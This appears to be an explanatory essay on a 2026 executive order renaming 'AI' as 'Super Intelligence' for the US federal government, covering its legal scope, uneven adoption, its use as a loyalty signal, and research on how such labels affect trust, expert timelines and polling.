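Faisal (2026), in *Trump Says SEC Will Make 'Super Intelligence' Mandatory in Place of 'AI'*, and Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, give the order's number as 14434. The order justifies the change on the grounds that American technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the term "artificial intelligence". It also gives a more promotional reason, that "Super Intelligence" better expresses the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". According to Stanciuc, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the old name implies that these tools merely copy human thinking.

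The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It exempts existing regulations, contracts and grants, and doesn't change any statute. According to Faisal, it also doesn't apply to independent regulators, private businesses or broadcasters. Agencies must therefore use both terms for years. For example, an October report on a project should use "SI" even though the project's August grant keeps "AI".

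Federal agencies must also "not acknowledge" the use of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in "any applicable setting". Read literally, this would stop an official from answering a letter about AI. But the policy applies only as far as the law permits, and officials must still cite statutes that contain the old term, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, from which the order takes its definition.

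That definition, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, describes artificial intelligence as "a machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Under the definition, such a system takes input from machines and people to perceive its environment, automatically turns what it perceives into a model, and uses the model to produce options for information or action.

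This definition does not require any level of ability. An email program's spam filter meets it because people give the filter the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox, and it builds a model from past messages, predicts whether a new message is junk, and moves the message accordingly. The filter is artificial intelligence under US law, so for the executive branch it is now Super Intelligence, even if it often makes mistakes. Halden, the imaginary program that only designs catalysts, also qualifies, as does GPT-6 Astra.

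Presidents of both parties had used this definition, though they disagreed about what the government should do about AI. Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) adopted it. Trump revoked that order, but his own AI order of January 2025 adopted the same definition, as the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* show.

Under the order, the borrowed definition may be temporary. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the proposal goes to the president first.

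### Use inside the government

After a month, *MIT Technology Review* surveyed the results in "Here's who is falling in line for Trump's 'Super Intelligence' loyalty test" (2 November). Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) summarises the report, which found that most government websites had quietly swapped in the new term. The table combines the magazine's examples with a few from Hendrix and Faisal.

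| Agency or official | What they wrote or said | New term? |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities | yes |
| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | used it in official communications | yes |
| Markwayne Mullin, homeland security secretary | corrected a reporter who had said "AI" | yes |
| National Institutes of Health | put up banners warning visitors that they may see both terms | both |
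| Federal Trade Commission | wrote "superintelligence" in a press release | misspelled |
| Pentagon | announced Project Meridian in the old terms a day after the order | no |
| Health and Human Services | issued press releases without it | no |
| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | said "AI" in an interview on 3 October | no |

The Pentagon's lapse is easy to excuse because someone probably wrote the announcement before the order came out. The Federal Trade Commission made a more interesting mistake by writing "superintelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence". It presumably meant ordinary AI, but researchers use the single lowercase word for something far beyond human ability.

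On 13 November, when a telecommunications failure had grounded every flight in the United States, a reporter asked Mullin whether AI might have caused it. Mullin corrected the reporter, saying "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," then added that he couldn't rule anything out. Hendrix thinks Mullin may have been half joking.

New bodies took the new name at or soon after their creation. The weekend before his UN speech, Trump announced an "AI Force". By 4 October it was the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority, which means Trump could rename it without asking Congress. He has made "Department of War" a secondary title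 for the Department of Defense, but only Congress can change a department's official name.

The government also has a website at si.gov, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, which applies the new name to old policies. It lists "The American SI Stack" under July 2025. The order that Trump signed that month was called *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, and its text, as reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, begins with "Artificial intelligence (AI)". The name "American SI Stack" does not appear in the official record of 2025. The White House published its fact sheet on the change under a menu that listed "Lead the World in AI" and a link to AI.gov.

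Anyone tracing federal policy now has to search for both names. "SI" is a poor search term because it already stands for the International System of Units, the modern metric system, and a federal agency publishes the American guide to using those units.

The president ordered officials to use the term, so most of the uses in the table don't show that they prefer it. The surveillance tender may do more to spread the term than any website, because companies that want a contract tend to repeat the customer's wording in their bids, and later in their manuals and invoices.

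### Companies and newsrooms

Usage outside the government is better evidence of whether the term has caught on, because people there could choose whether to use it. *MIT Technology Review* cites a CNBC analysis of technology companies' October earnings calls, which found that only Zuckerberg and Musk used the new term consistently, while executives of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet kept to "AI". Alphabet's executives did so even though Pichai had signed the accord at the White House a month earlier.

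Zuckerberg had the least to change because he already used the term "personal superintelligence". Musk posted "No more AI. SI. It's better" and promised to rename his company's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, but he kept using both terms outside the earnings call. Huang, who was then still running Nvidia, defended Trump's choice in a Bloomberg interview on 14 October.

Newspapers and broadcasters have mostly ignored the new name, including some that Trump might have expected to use it. He complained on 27 October that *The Wall Street Journal* wouldn't use the term, which he called "the name which virtually everyone else is using, or soon will be". *MIT Technology Review* found that Newsmax, a conservative channel, wasn't using it either. On 28 November Trump wrote that Fox News wasn't using it, but that Super Intelligence would "always win out".

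At the UN, Trump had wondered aloud whether he had the power to change the word. After two months, he had changed it in much of the government's writing but hardly anywhere else. Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) reports that his earlier names, "Gulf of America" for the Gulf of Mexico and "Lake America" for Lake Ontario, have not come into wide use either.

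### A test of loyalty

In a Truth Social post that Faisal dates to 8 October, Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" The phrase is not in the order. In *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, published the next day in the conservative magazine *The New American*, Kyrylenko (2026) objected that technological ambitions don't override constitutional rights.

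*MIT Technology Review* thinks the most serious problem with the new name is that people who use it signal allegiance to the administration, and people who don't may become targets. Newsroom America summarises the newsletter's argument in *MIT Technology Review reports on "reverse game theory" for AI control* (2026). The precedent is the Associated Press, which the administration barred from some White House events after the agency declined to adopt "Gulf of America".

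"AGI" once served a similar purpose, when Jack Clark called it a shibboleth. But researchers used it to find colleagues who shared an unpopular ambition, and nobody powerful was listening for it. "Super Intelligence" is a better test of loyalty because the order changes little else. People who say "SI" and people who say "AI" are describing the same chatbot, so a listener learns mainly how the speaker wants to stand with the president.

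In the first two months, the reported penalty for saying "AI" was an insult from Trump, not a lost contract or lost access. The executives of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet evidently judged that they could tolerate it. Smaller companies that depend on federal money may judge differently. A company that changes its vocabulary out of caution is unlikely to say so, which makes it hard to tell political pressure from real agreement, and Musk, for example, may simply like the name.

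### Whether the new name is more accurate

Herbert Simon and Ben Goertzel made the same complaint about "artificial" before Trump did. The word can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or made by people, as in artificial light, which is real light. John McCarthy meant it in the second sense. After seventy years of use, the word has probably lost most of the bad associations that worried Simon.

The administration's historical argument is weaker, because the Dartmouth proposal already covered every feature of intelligence. Today's systems would astonish its four authors in many ways, but they do not "far exceed" what the proposal described. The best ones still fall short of it in some areas, such as remembering what a user told them last month.

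The fact sheet's point about copying is stronger, because the proposal did use the word "simulate". But McCarthy came to treat intelligence as an ability that a machine can itself have. On that view, a machine that proves a new theorem isn't copying anyone, and "artificial intelligence" describes it correctly.

Whether "super" exaggerates depends on the system. Astra and its rivals surpass nearly everyone at advanced mathematics, so the word is fair for that kind of work. But the order applies it to everything in section 9401(3), including spam filters, for which it is an exaggeration. Someone at the Department of Agriculture who reads that a "Super Intelligence" sorts the incoming mail might reasonably trust it more than the facts justify. Experiments could test whether people respond this way, but the order cites none.

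The day after the UN speech, Croxton raised another objection, that "super intelligence" was already a term of art. Trump's other name changes did not have this problem. No other place was called the "Gulf of America", so the new name could confuse a sailor only briefly. A closer comparison would be renaming the Gulf "the Pacific", which is already the name of another body of water.

The administration itself has slipped into the older meaning, in which Super Intelligence is something that nobody has yet. The front page of si.gov says that "America is in a race for *Super Intelligence*" and intends to win it, and Trump has said that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins". These slogans make sense only in the older meaning, because the order's definition includes spam filters, which the United States and every other country with email already have.

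Words change meaning, and researchers could replace "superintelligence" with "artificial superintelligence" or "vastly superhuman AI", defined in a footnote. The confusion is worse in politics, where people mostly hear the words without the definitions. On 23 September, while American diplomats were saying "super intelligence" at the Security Council, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described a bill that used the word for something quite different. A voter who has learned the president's vocabulary could easily think the bill would ban all AI. Nothing suggests that Trump chose the name to cause this misunderstanding. He had been complaining about "artificial" for more than a year by then, and would have been almost as happy with "supreme".

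### Whether anyone's legal duties have changed

A legal duty usually applies to whatever meets a definition, so if a new term keeps the old definition, the duty should still cover the same systems.

Suppose the Department of Energy rents Halden under a contract that requires the supplier to report each year on the errors of any "AI system". If both sides signed before 29 September, the contract keeps its wording, because the order exempts existing contracts. If they renew it in November and write "SI system" instead, citing section 9401(3), the supplier must still provide the same report.

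If the department's lawyers write "Super Intelligence" and forget the cross-reference, the supplier could stop reporting and argue that a program unable to answer an email is not a super intelligence. The department would reply that the president had defined the term for the whole executive branch, and this reply would probably succeed. But American courts often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, which here would be the government. The supplier would have had no such argument under the old wording, because people don't expect much of something called "AI". The cross-reference prevents the problem, but every drafter in every agency has to remember to include it.

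The order can't change duties set by statute. If Congress has required an agency to publish a list of its AI systems, the agency must still publish it, and changing the heading to "SI" doesn't change which systems belong on it. An official also can't ignore a citizen's request for records about "AI" on the ground that the government no longer acknowledges the term. The order doesn't affect state or foreign laws, such as California's definition of frontier models or the EU's definition of general-purpose models.

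Only federal employees' duties have clearly changed. They must use the new words, and *MIT Technology Review* found that they are spending time writing guides on how to do it.

Kratsios's proposal could have far larger effects. Lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein raised this possibility with clients in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*. If Congress only replaced one name with the other in section 9401(3), its staff would have many cross-references to correct, but nothing else would change. If it also required a system to outperform people, as the word "super" suggests, then spam filters, Halden's weaker competitors and most business software would fall outside the definition and every order or law that borrows it. A company might then escape a duty without changing its software. Congress could adopt the same requirement under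 the old name, but the new name makes a demanding definition look natural.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, could extend use of the term beyond the government without waiting for Congress. On 28 November, the day Kratsios's proposal was due, Trump complained that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". He wrote that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, would "soon be making that term mandatory". The SEC has no authority over the terms broadcasters use, so any such requirement would presumably apply to the documents that listed companies publish for investors. By that evening the commission had not proposed a rule or issued guidance.

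The SEC has already begun using the term. Its examinations division used "super intelligence (SI)" throughout the non-binding priorities it published on 23 October, and Atkins spoke of the rise of SI at a data roundtable in November, as Bulusu (2026) reported in *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards*. Faisal writes that the order excludes independent regulators such as the SEC, while *The Hill*, cited by Inquisitr, said it probably covered the agency. If Faisal is right, the SEC is one of the few federal bodies to have adopted the term voluntarily.

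Binding companies would be much harder. Faisal describes the options. The commission's staff could issue guidance and question companies that keep writing "AI", or the commission could use a power to define terms and warn that other wording might mislead investors. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, with public comment and a cost estimate. Companies could then challenge the rule in court as compelled speech. American courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, but a judge might not consider "Super Intelligence" such a fact.

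The commission would also have to reconcile such a rule with its penalties for exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 it penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for overstating their use of AI to clients. Under the rule, a company whose most advanced AI is a spam filter would have to tell its shareholders that it uses Super Intelligence.

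## What wording does to public opinion and expert forecasts

Researchers could test whether the name "Super Intelligence" makes people expect more of a spam filter by describing the same filter to everyone, changing only the name, and comparing their reactions. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment comparing "AGI", "superintelligence" and "Super Intelligence", but there are useful experiments on more ordinary terms.

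### Experiments that change only the label

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on names for software that makes decisions. In one, 397 people, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence". They rated what the term meant to them on scales from 1 to 5, without reading a description of any system.

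People attributed more human characteristics to "artificial intelligence" than to most of the other terms. They also considered it more capable than an "algorithm", an "automated system" or "machine learning", although developers build most AI with machine learning.

| Judgement | Share of the variation in ratings that the term explained |
|---|---|
| familiarity | 44% |
| tangibility (having a clear picture in mind) | 36% |
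| capability | 18% |
| whether humans can control it | 14% |
| likeness to a human | 14% |
| complexity | 11% |

The top two figures are less impressive than they look, because people use computers every day and seldom meet anything called a "sophisticated statistical model". Participants were given no description, so they probably pictured a different thing for each term. These ratings therefore don't show how they would judge one system under two names.

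The term used for a system made no significant difference when people judged whether it would be better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks. On a five-point scale, no term's estimated score differed from the score for "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14, whereas the scores for predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness were 1.8 points apart. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led people to treat every term as "not a human".

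Their other experiment was a fairer test, because its stories described the system doing a particular job. In one story, it told a factory worker which machine part to check. In another, it evaluated a call centre worker from recordings of customer calls. Each of the 622 participants read one story, which used one of six terms for the system or replaced it with "a manager", and then rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7.

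Average trust in the call-centre system ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 depending on the term, and in the factory system from 4.60 to 5.28. Changing the term could shift trust by more than a point, but what the system did mattered more, since even the least trusted term in the factory scored higher than the most trusted one in the call centre. Each average comes from only about 44 people, so the gap between the highest and lowest averages probably exaggerates the usual effect of changing the term.

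Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". Participants in the other experiment had rated AI as highly capable, so a name that suggests more ability may not bring more trust. No name seems to work best everywhere, since "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six terms in the call centre and the worst in the factory. The choice of term had no significant effect on answers to seven questions about whether the procedure was just.

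The stories came from an earlier study by Lee, who called the system an "algorithm" and found no significant difference between trust in it and trust in a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but the other four terms led to significantly lower trust than in a manager. They conclude that the choice of word can determine whether a study confirms an earlier one. That is probably right, but "algorithm" was one of those four terms, so wording can't fully explain why the two studies differed.

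A more recent experiment, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), gave 250 people one of five definitions of AI. All five described finding patterns in large amounts of data, so the experiment did not test names for more powerful systems.

An experiment on "Super Intelligence" would need many more people. If 58% of people supported a rule about "AI" and 53% supported the same rule about "Super Intelligence", researchers would need about 1,500 people for each term to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also give some participants a definition, because Langer and colleagues expect labels to matter less when people know more about the system.

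### Two questions about the same event

Even AI researchers, who know the subject, have given forecasts decades apart when asked two similar but differently worded questions.

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude advantages that come from simply being human, such as being acceptable as a juror.

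The combined forecasts gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116. Earlier surveys, including the one of 352 researchers reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had produced similar gaps.

| Year of survey | HLMI, 50% chance by | Full automation of labor, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
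| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This is strange because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task in bookkeeping, including dealing with clients and noticing that an invoice looks wrong, they can do bookkeeping. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI.

The questions differ in more than the name. People who forecast full automation had first answered questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon, and thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Despite the instructions, some people may also have thought that "occupation" included physical work or social acceptance but "task" did not.

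The form of the question also affects forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of arriving, and others how likely it was to arrive by a given year. The second question tends to produce later dates. The surveys combined both kinds of answer, so this doesn't explain the gap, but it is another reason not to treat 2047 as precise.

Because the researchers were assigned their questions at random, the gap probably comes from the questionnaire rather than from differences between respondents. But the gap doesn't show how much the names contributed. To find out, Grace and colleagues would have to change only the label and keep the definition, the assumptions and the preceding questions the same.

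People have also used the same label for different milestones. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, HLMI only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 people in that survey had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the field's most cited authors. Comparing the survey's dates with those from 2023 therefore mixes different milestones and different groups of experts.

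### The 2026 forecasting panel

For Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records answered questions about AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by how people performed in 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
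- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

These dates are close to the 2047 forecast for HLMI, but the milestones differ. HLMI has to do physical work, manage every task and cost less than people, while the panel's AGI can leave out physical work, fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost several times as much as a person. It is easier to build in those respects, so one might expect an earlier date, especially after three more years of progress. But it also has to beat very good professionals, be on sale and convince most of a panel.

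The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts considered 80% likely. Multiplying that by the 50% conditional chance of arrival by 2050 gives an overall chance of only 40% by that year. The experts put the 75% point at 2065, under the same condition. On a straight line between those two points, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is a rough estimate, because the medians come from different people's answers, but leaving out the condition makes the forecast sound about seven years earlier than it is.

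The panellists were forecasting agreement among themselves, which is another complication. A panellist could be sure that a system will meet the definition by 2045 and still expect colleagues to dispute it until 2055. Such questions are easy to misreport. The institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, after readers found an error involving a question of this kind in an earlier survey.

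The June post also describes AGI, in a footnote, as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile, so someone who read only the footnote would think the panel had forecast a more capable system than it did.

The same panel forecast when AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Success was measured with METR's existing tests, so these differences more likely reflect different beliefs about AI than different interpretations of a term.

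Even experienced forecasters rarely share a definition of AGI. FutureSearch groups several people's forecasts under a definition based on automating most cognitive work, but acknowledges that some of the forecasts don't fit it well. The comparison is still useful for tracking how each person's forecast changes, provided that person keeps the same definition, but less useful for determining who expects AGI first.

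### Polls on AGI and superintelligence

Few polls measure how many people recognise these terms. EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) reports that CNN's Harry Enten found more Google searches for "artificial intelligence" than for "super intelligence" in all 50 states over the previous month. Search volume doesn't measure whether people know what the terms mean.

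Pollsters can avoid the problem by using plainer words. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025, 49% expected "expert-level" AI within two years and 49% expected "superhuman" AI within five. Respondents evidently saw these as different stages, but they might not have separated "AGI" from "superintelligence" as clearly.

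Several polls have asked about limits on AI beyond human level. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Anthis and Pauketat (2024) asked about possible bans. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) covers a poll on a bill in Congress. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll by the communications firm Bryson Gillette.

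| Poll | Date | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 2023 | US voters | regulation to actively prevent "superintelligence" | 63% for, 16% against, 21% unsure |
| Anthis and Pauketat | 2023 | US adults | a ban on "smarter-than-human AI" | 63% for |
| Sanders–Casar bill | September 2026 | US voters | a bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence | 68% for |
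| Bryson Gillette | September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | companies building "superintelligent AI" | 58% against |

The two results of 63% don't show whether "superintelligence" and "smarter-than-human AI" have the same effect on people, because one poll was about regulation, the other was about a ban, and the respondents came from different groups. The results could match by coincidence if one wording raised support and the other differences lowered it.

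The ten-point difference between the 2026 polls is also hard to interpret. A person can oppose companies building something without wanting Congress to ban it, or the reverse. The bill also combined two proposals, so some people may have supported it mainly for the pause. Bryson Gillette told respondents that superintelligent AI meant AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. A poll of 1,000 people also has a margin of error of about three points, and sponsors choose which questions to ask and results to publicise.

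Anthis and Pauketat avoided some of these problems by asking about two kinds of AI in one survey. Support for a ban was 69% for "sentient" AI, six points higher than for smarter-than-human AI. But a sentient system has feelings and need not be intelligent, so respondents were judging different kinds of system. To isolate the effect of a word, a pollster has to split one sample at random and ask each half the same question with a different term. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) recommends a similar experiment with definitions of AI, because people who object to "AI" may be imagining something more autonomous than the software in use.

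People also worry when pollsters say only "AI". In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), and eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a possible threat to human survival. So the prefix "super" isn't necessary for widespread concern, though it might add to it.

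What people have in mind when they hear "AI" may matter more than the name. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* argues that most people think of everyday uses and see AI as mostly positive, while those who consider its effects on society are much more sceptical. If so, asking first about job losses rather than phone assistants could change a poll's results, even if the wording is "AI" throughout. Names can also have associations unrelated to technology. Trump changed his social media poll after the name he had proposed angered some religious followers, according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026).

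### The AP Stylebook and words for minds

Journalists also have to choose verbs for what AI does. On 23 September 2026 the Associated Press Stylebook, a guide that many American newsrooms follow, posted that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and advised writers to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. A month earlier, someone had asked the Stylebook to ban "hallucinate" for AI errors, arguing that the word was inaccurate and friendly to the industry, according to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026).

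Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, collects objections from people at AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make such confident claims about metaphysics. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people often use words for mental states without meaning them literally, and that an AP film review had described a fictional robot as mourning. Dean Ball of OpenAI argued that a definition of thinking must be wrong if it excludes systems that solve the famous mathematics problems known as the Millennium Problems.

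If thinking is an ability, as Ball assumes, the new proofs are strong evidence that AI can think, but not that it feels or wants anything. The Stylebook combined these questions in one sentence, which made its claim stronger than its advice needed. Nobody has established that a chatbot "wants" anything, and that is enough reason for an editor to ask reporters not to write that it does.

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) give practical reasons for similar advice. They think describing these systems in human terms makes it harder to discuss what they do and when to use them. They recommend describing what people build or use a system to do, even if the sentence gets longer.

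In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes readers' views. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans online and gave them seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got human-like wording and the rest got plainer wording. For example, the human-like version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the plainer version to "the mechanisms behind them". A smaller group read unedited articles about severe dangers from AI. The researchers had 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

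Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control, whether AI will replace workers, whether safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. The researchers compared the changes using Bayes factors, which express how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like wording on twelve of the thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI would match human teachers.

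The articles about danger had a clearer effect. After reading them, participants had a worse view of AI's impact on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). The result on society is more reliable because participants answered the same question in both surveys. The questions about testing changed between surveys, which could explain some of the apparent loss of confidence. This does not affect the comparison between human-like and plain wording, because both groups answered the same questions.

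Hou and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Inie and others also found no overall effect of human-like language on trust. These findings are compatible with Langer and colleagues' results. Participants in the Chris experiment knew little about the system beyond its name and job, whereas Hou and colleagues gave theirs several pages of information. Hou and colleagues also changed mainly the descriptions, while Langer and colleagues changed the name.

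A single reading session can't show what happens to people who read every day for years that chatbots "think". Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and add that even a small effect could matter across a large population. Still, their results weaken the claim that one article using verbs like "think" will noticeably mislead its readers.

### From a label to a policy

None of these experiments measured votes, lobbying or legislation. Langer and colleagues suggest that the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* might have attracted less attention if the title had said "Trustworthy Computer Programs". That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a title that attracts attention does not necessarily win support.

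Their participants were much like voters who see only a headline about a bill. Legislators who read the bill's definitions have more information, so the name should affect them less. A label therefore probably has more influence on whether people notice a proposal and how they first react to it than on the detailed rules that follow.

Whether a new name could reverse public opinion also depends on the size of the existing majority. If eight in ten people want the government to keep AI under human control, the name would have to change the minds of more than three in ten people to reverse the result. No experiment described here shows an effect on policy support anywhere near that large, though a shift of five points could decide a close vote.

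Enten doubts that renaming AI will improve public opinion of it and cites polling that put approval of Trump's handling of AI at 30%. That figure measures opinion of his record on AI, so it can't show whether "Super Intelligence" sounds better than "artificial intelligence".

The consequences of wording are easier to see in forecasts. A child born in 2026 would be 21 in 2047 and 90 in 2116. A government that plans its schools or pensions around either date needs to know which question the researchers answered.
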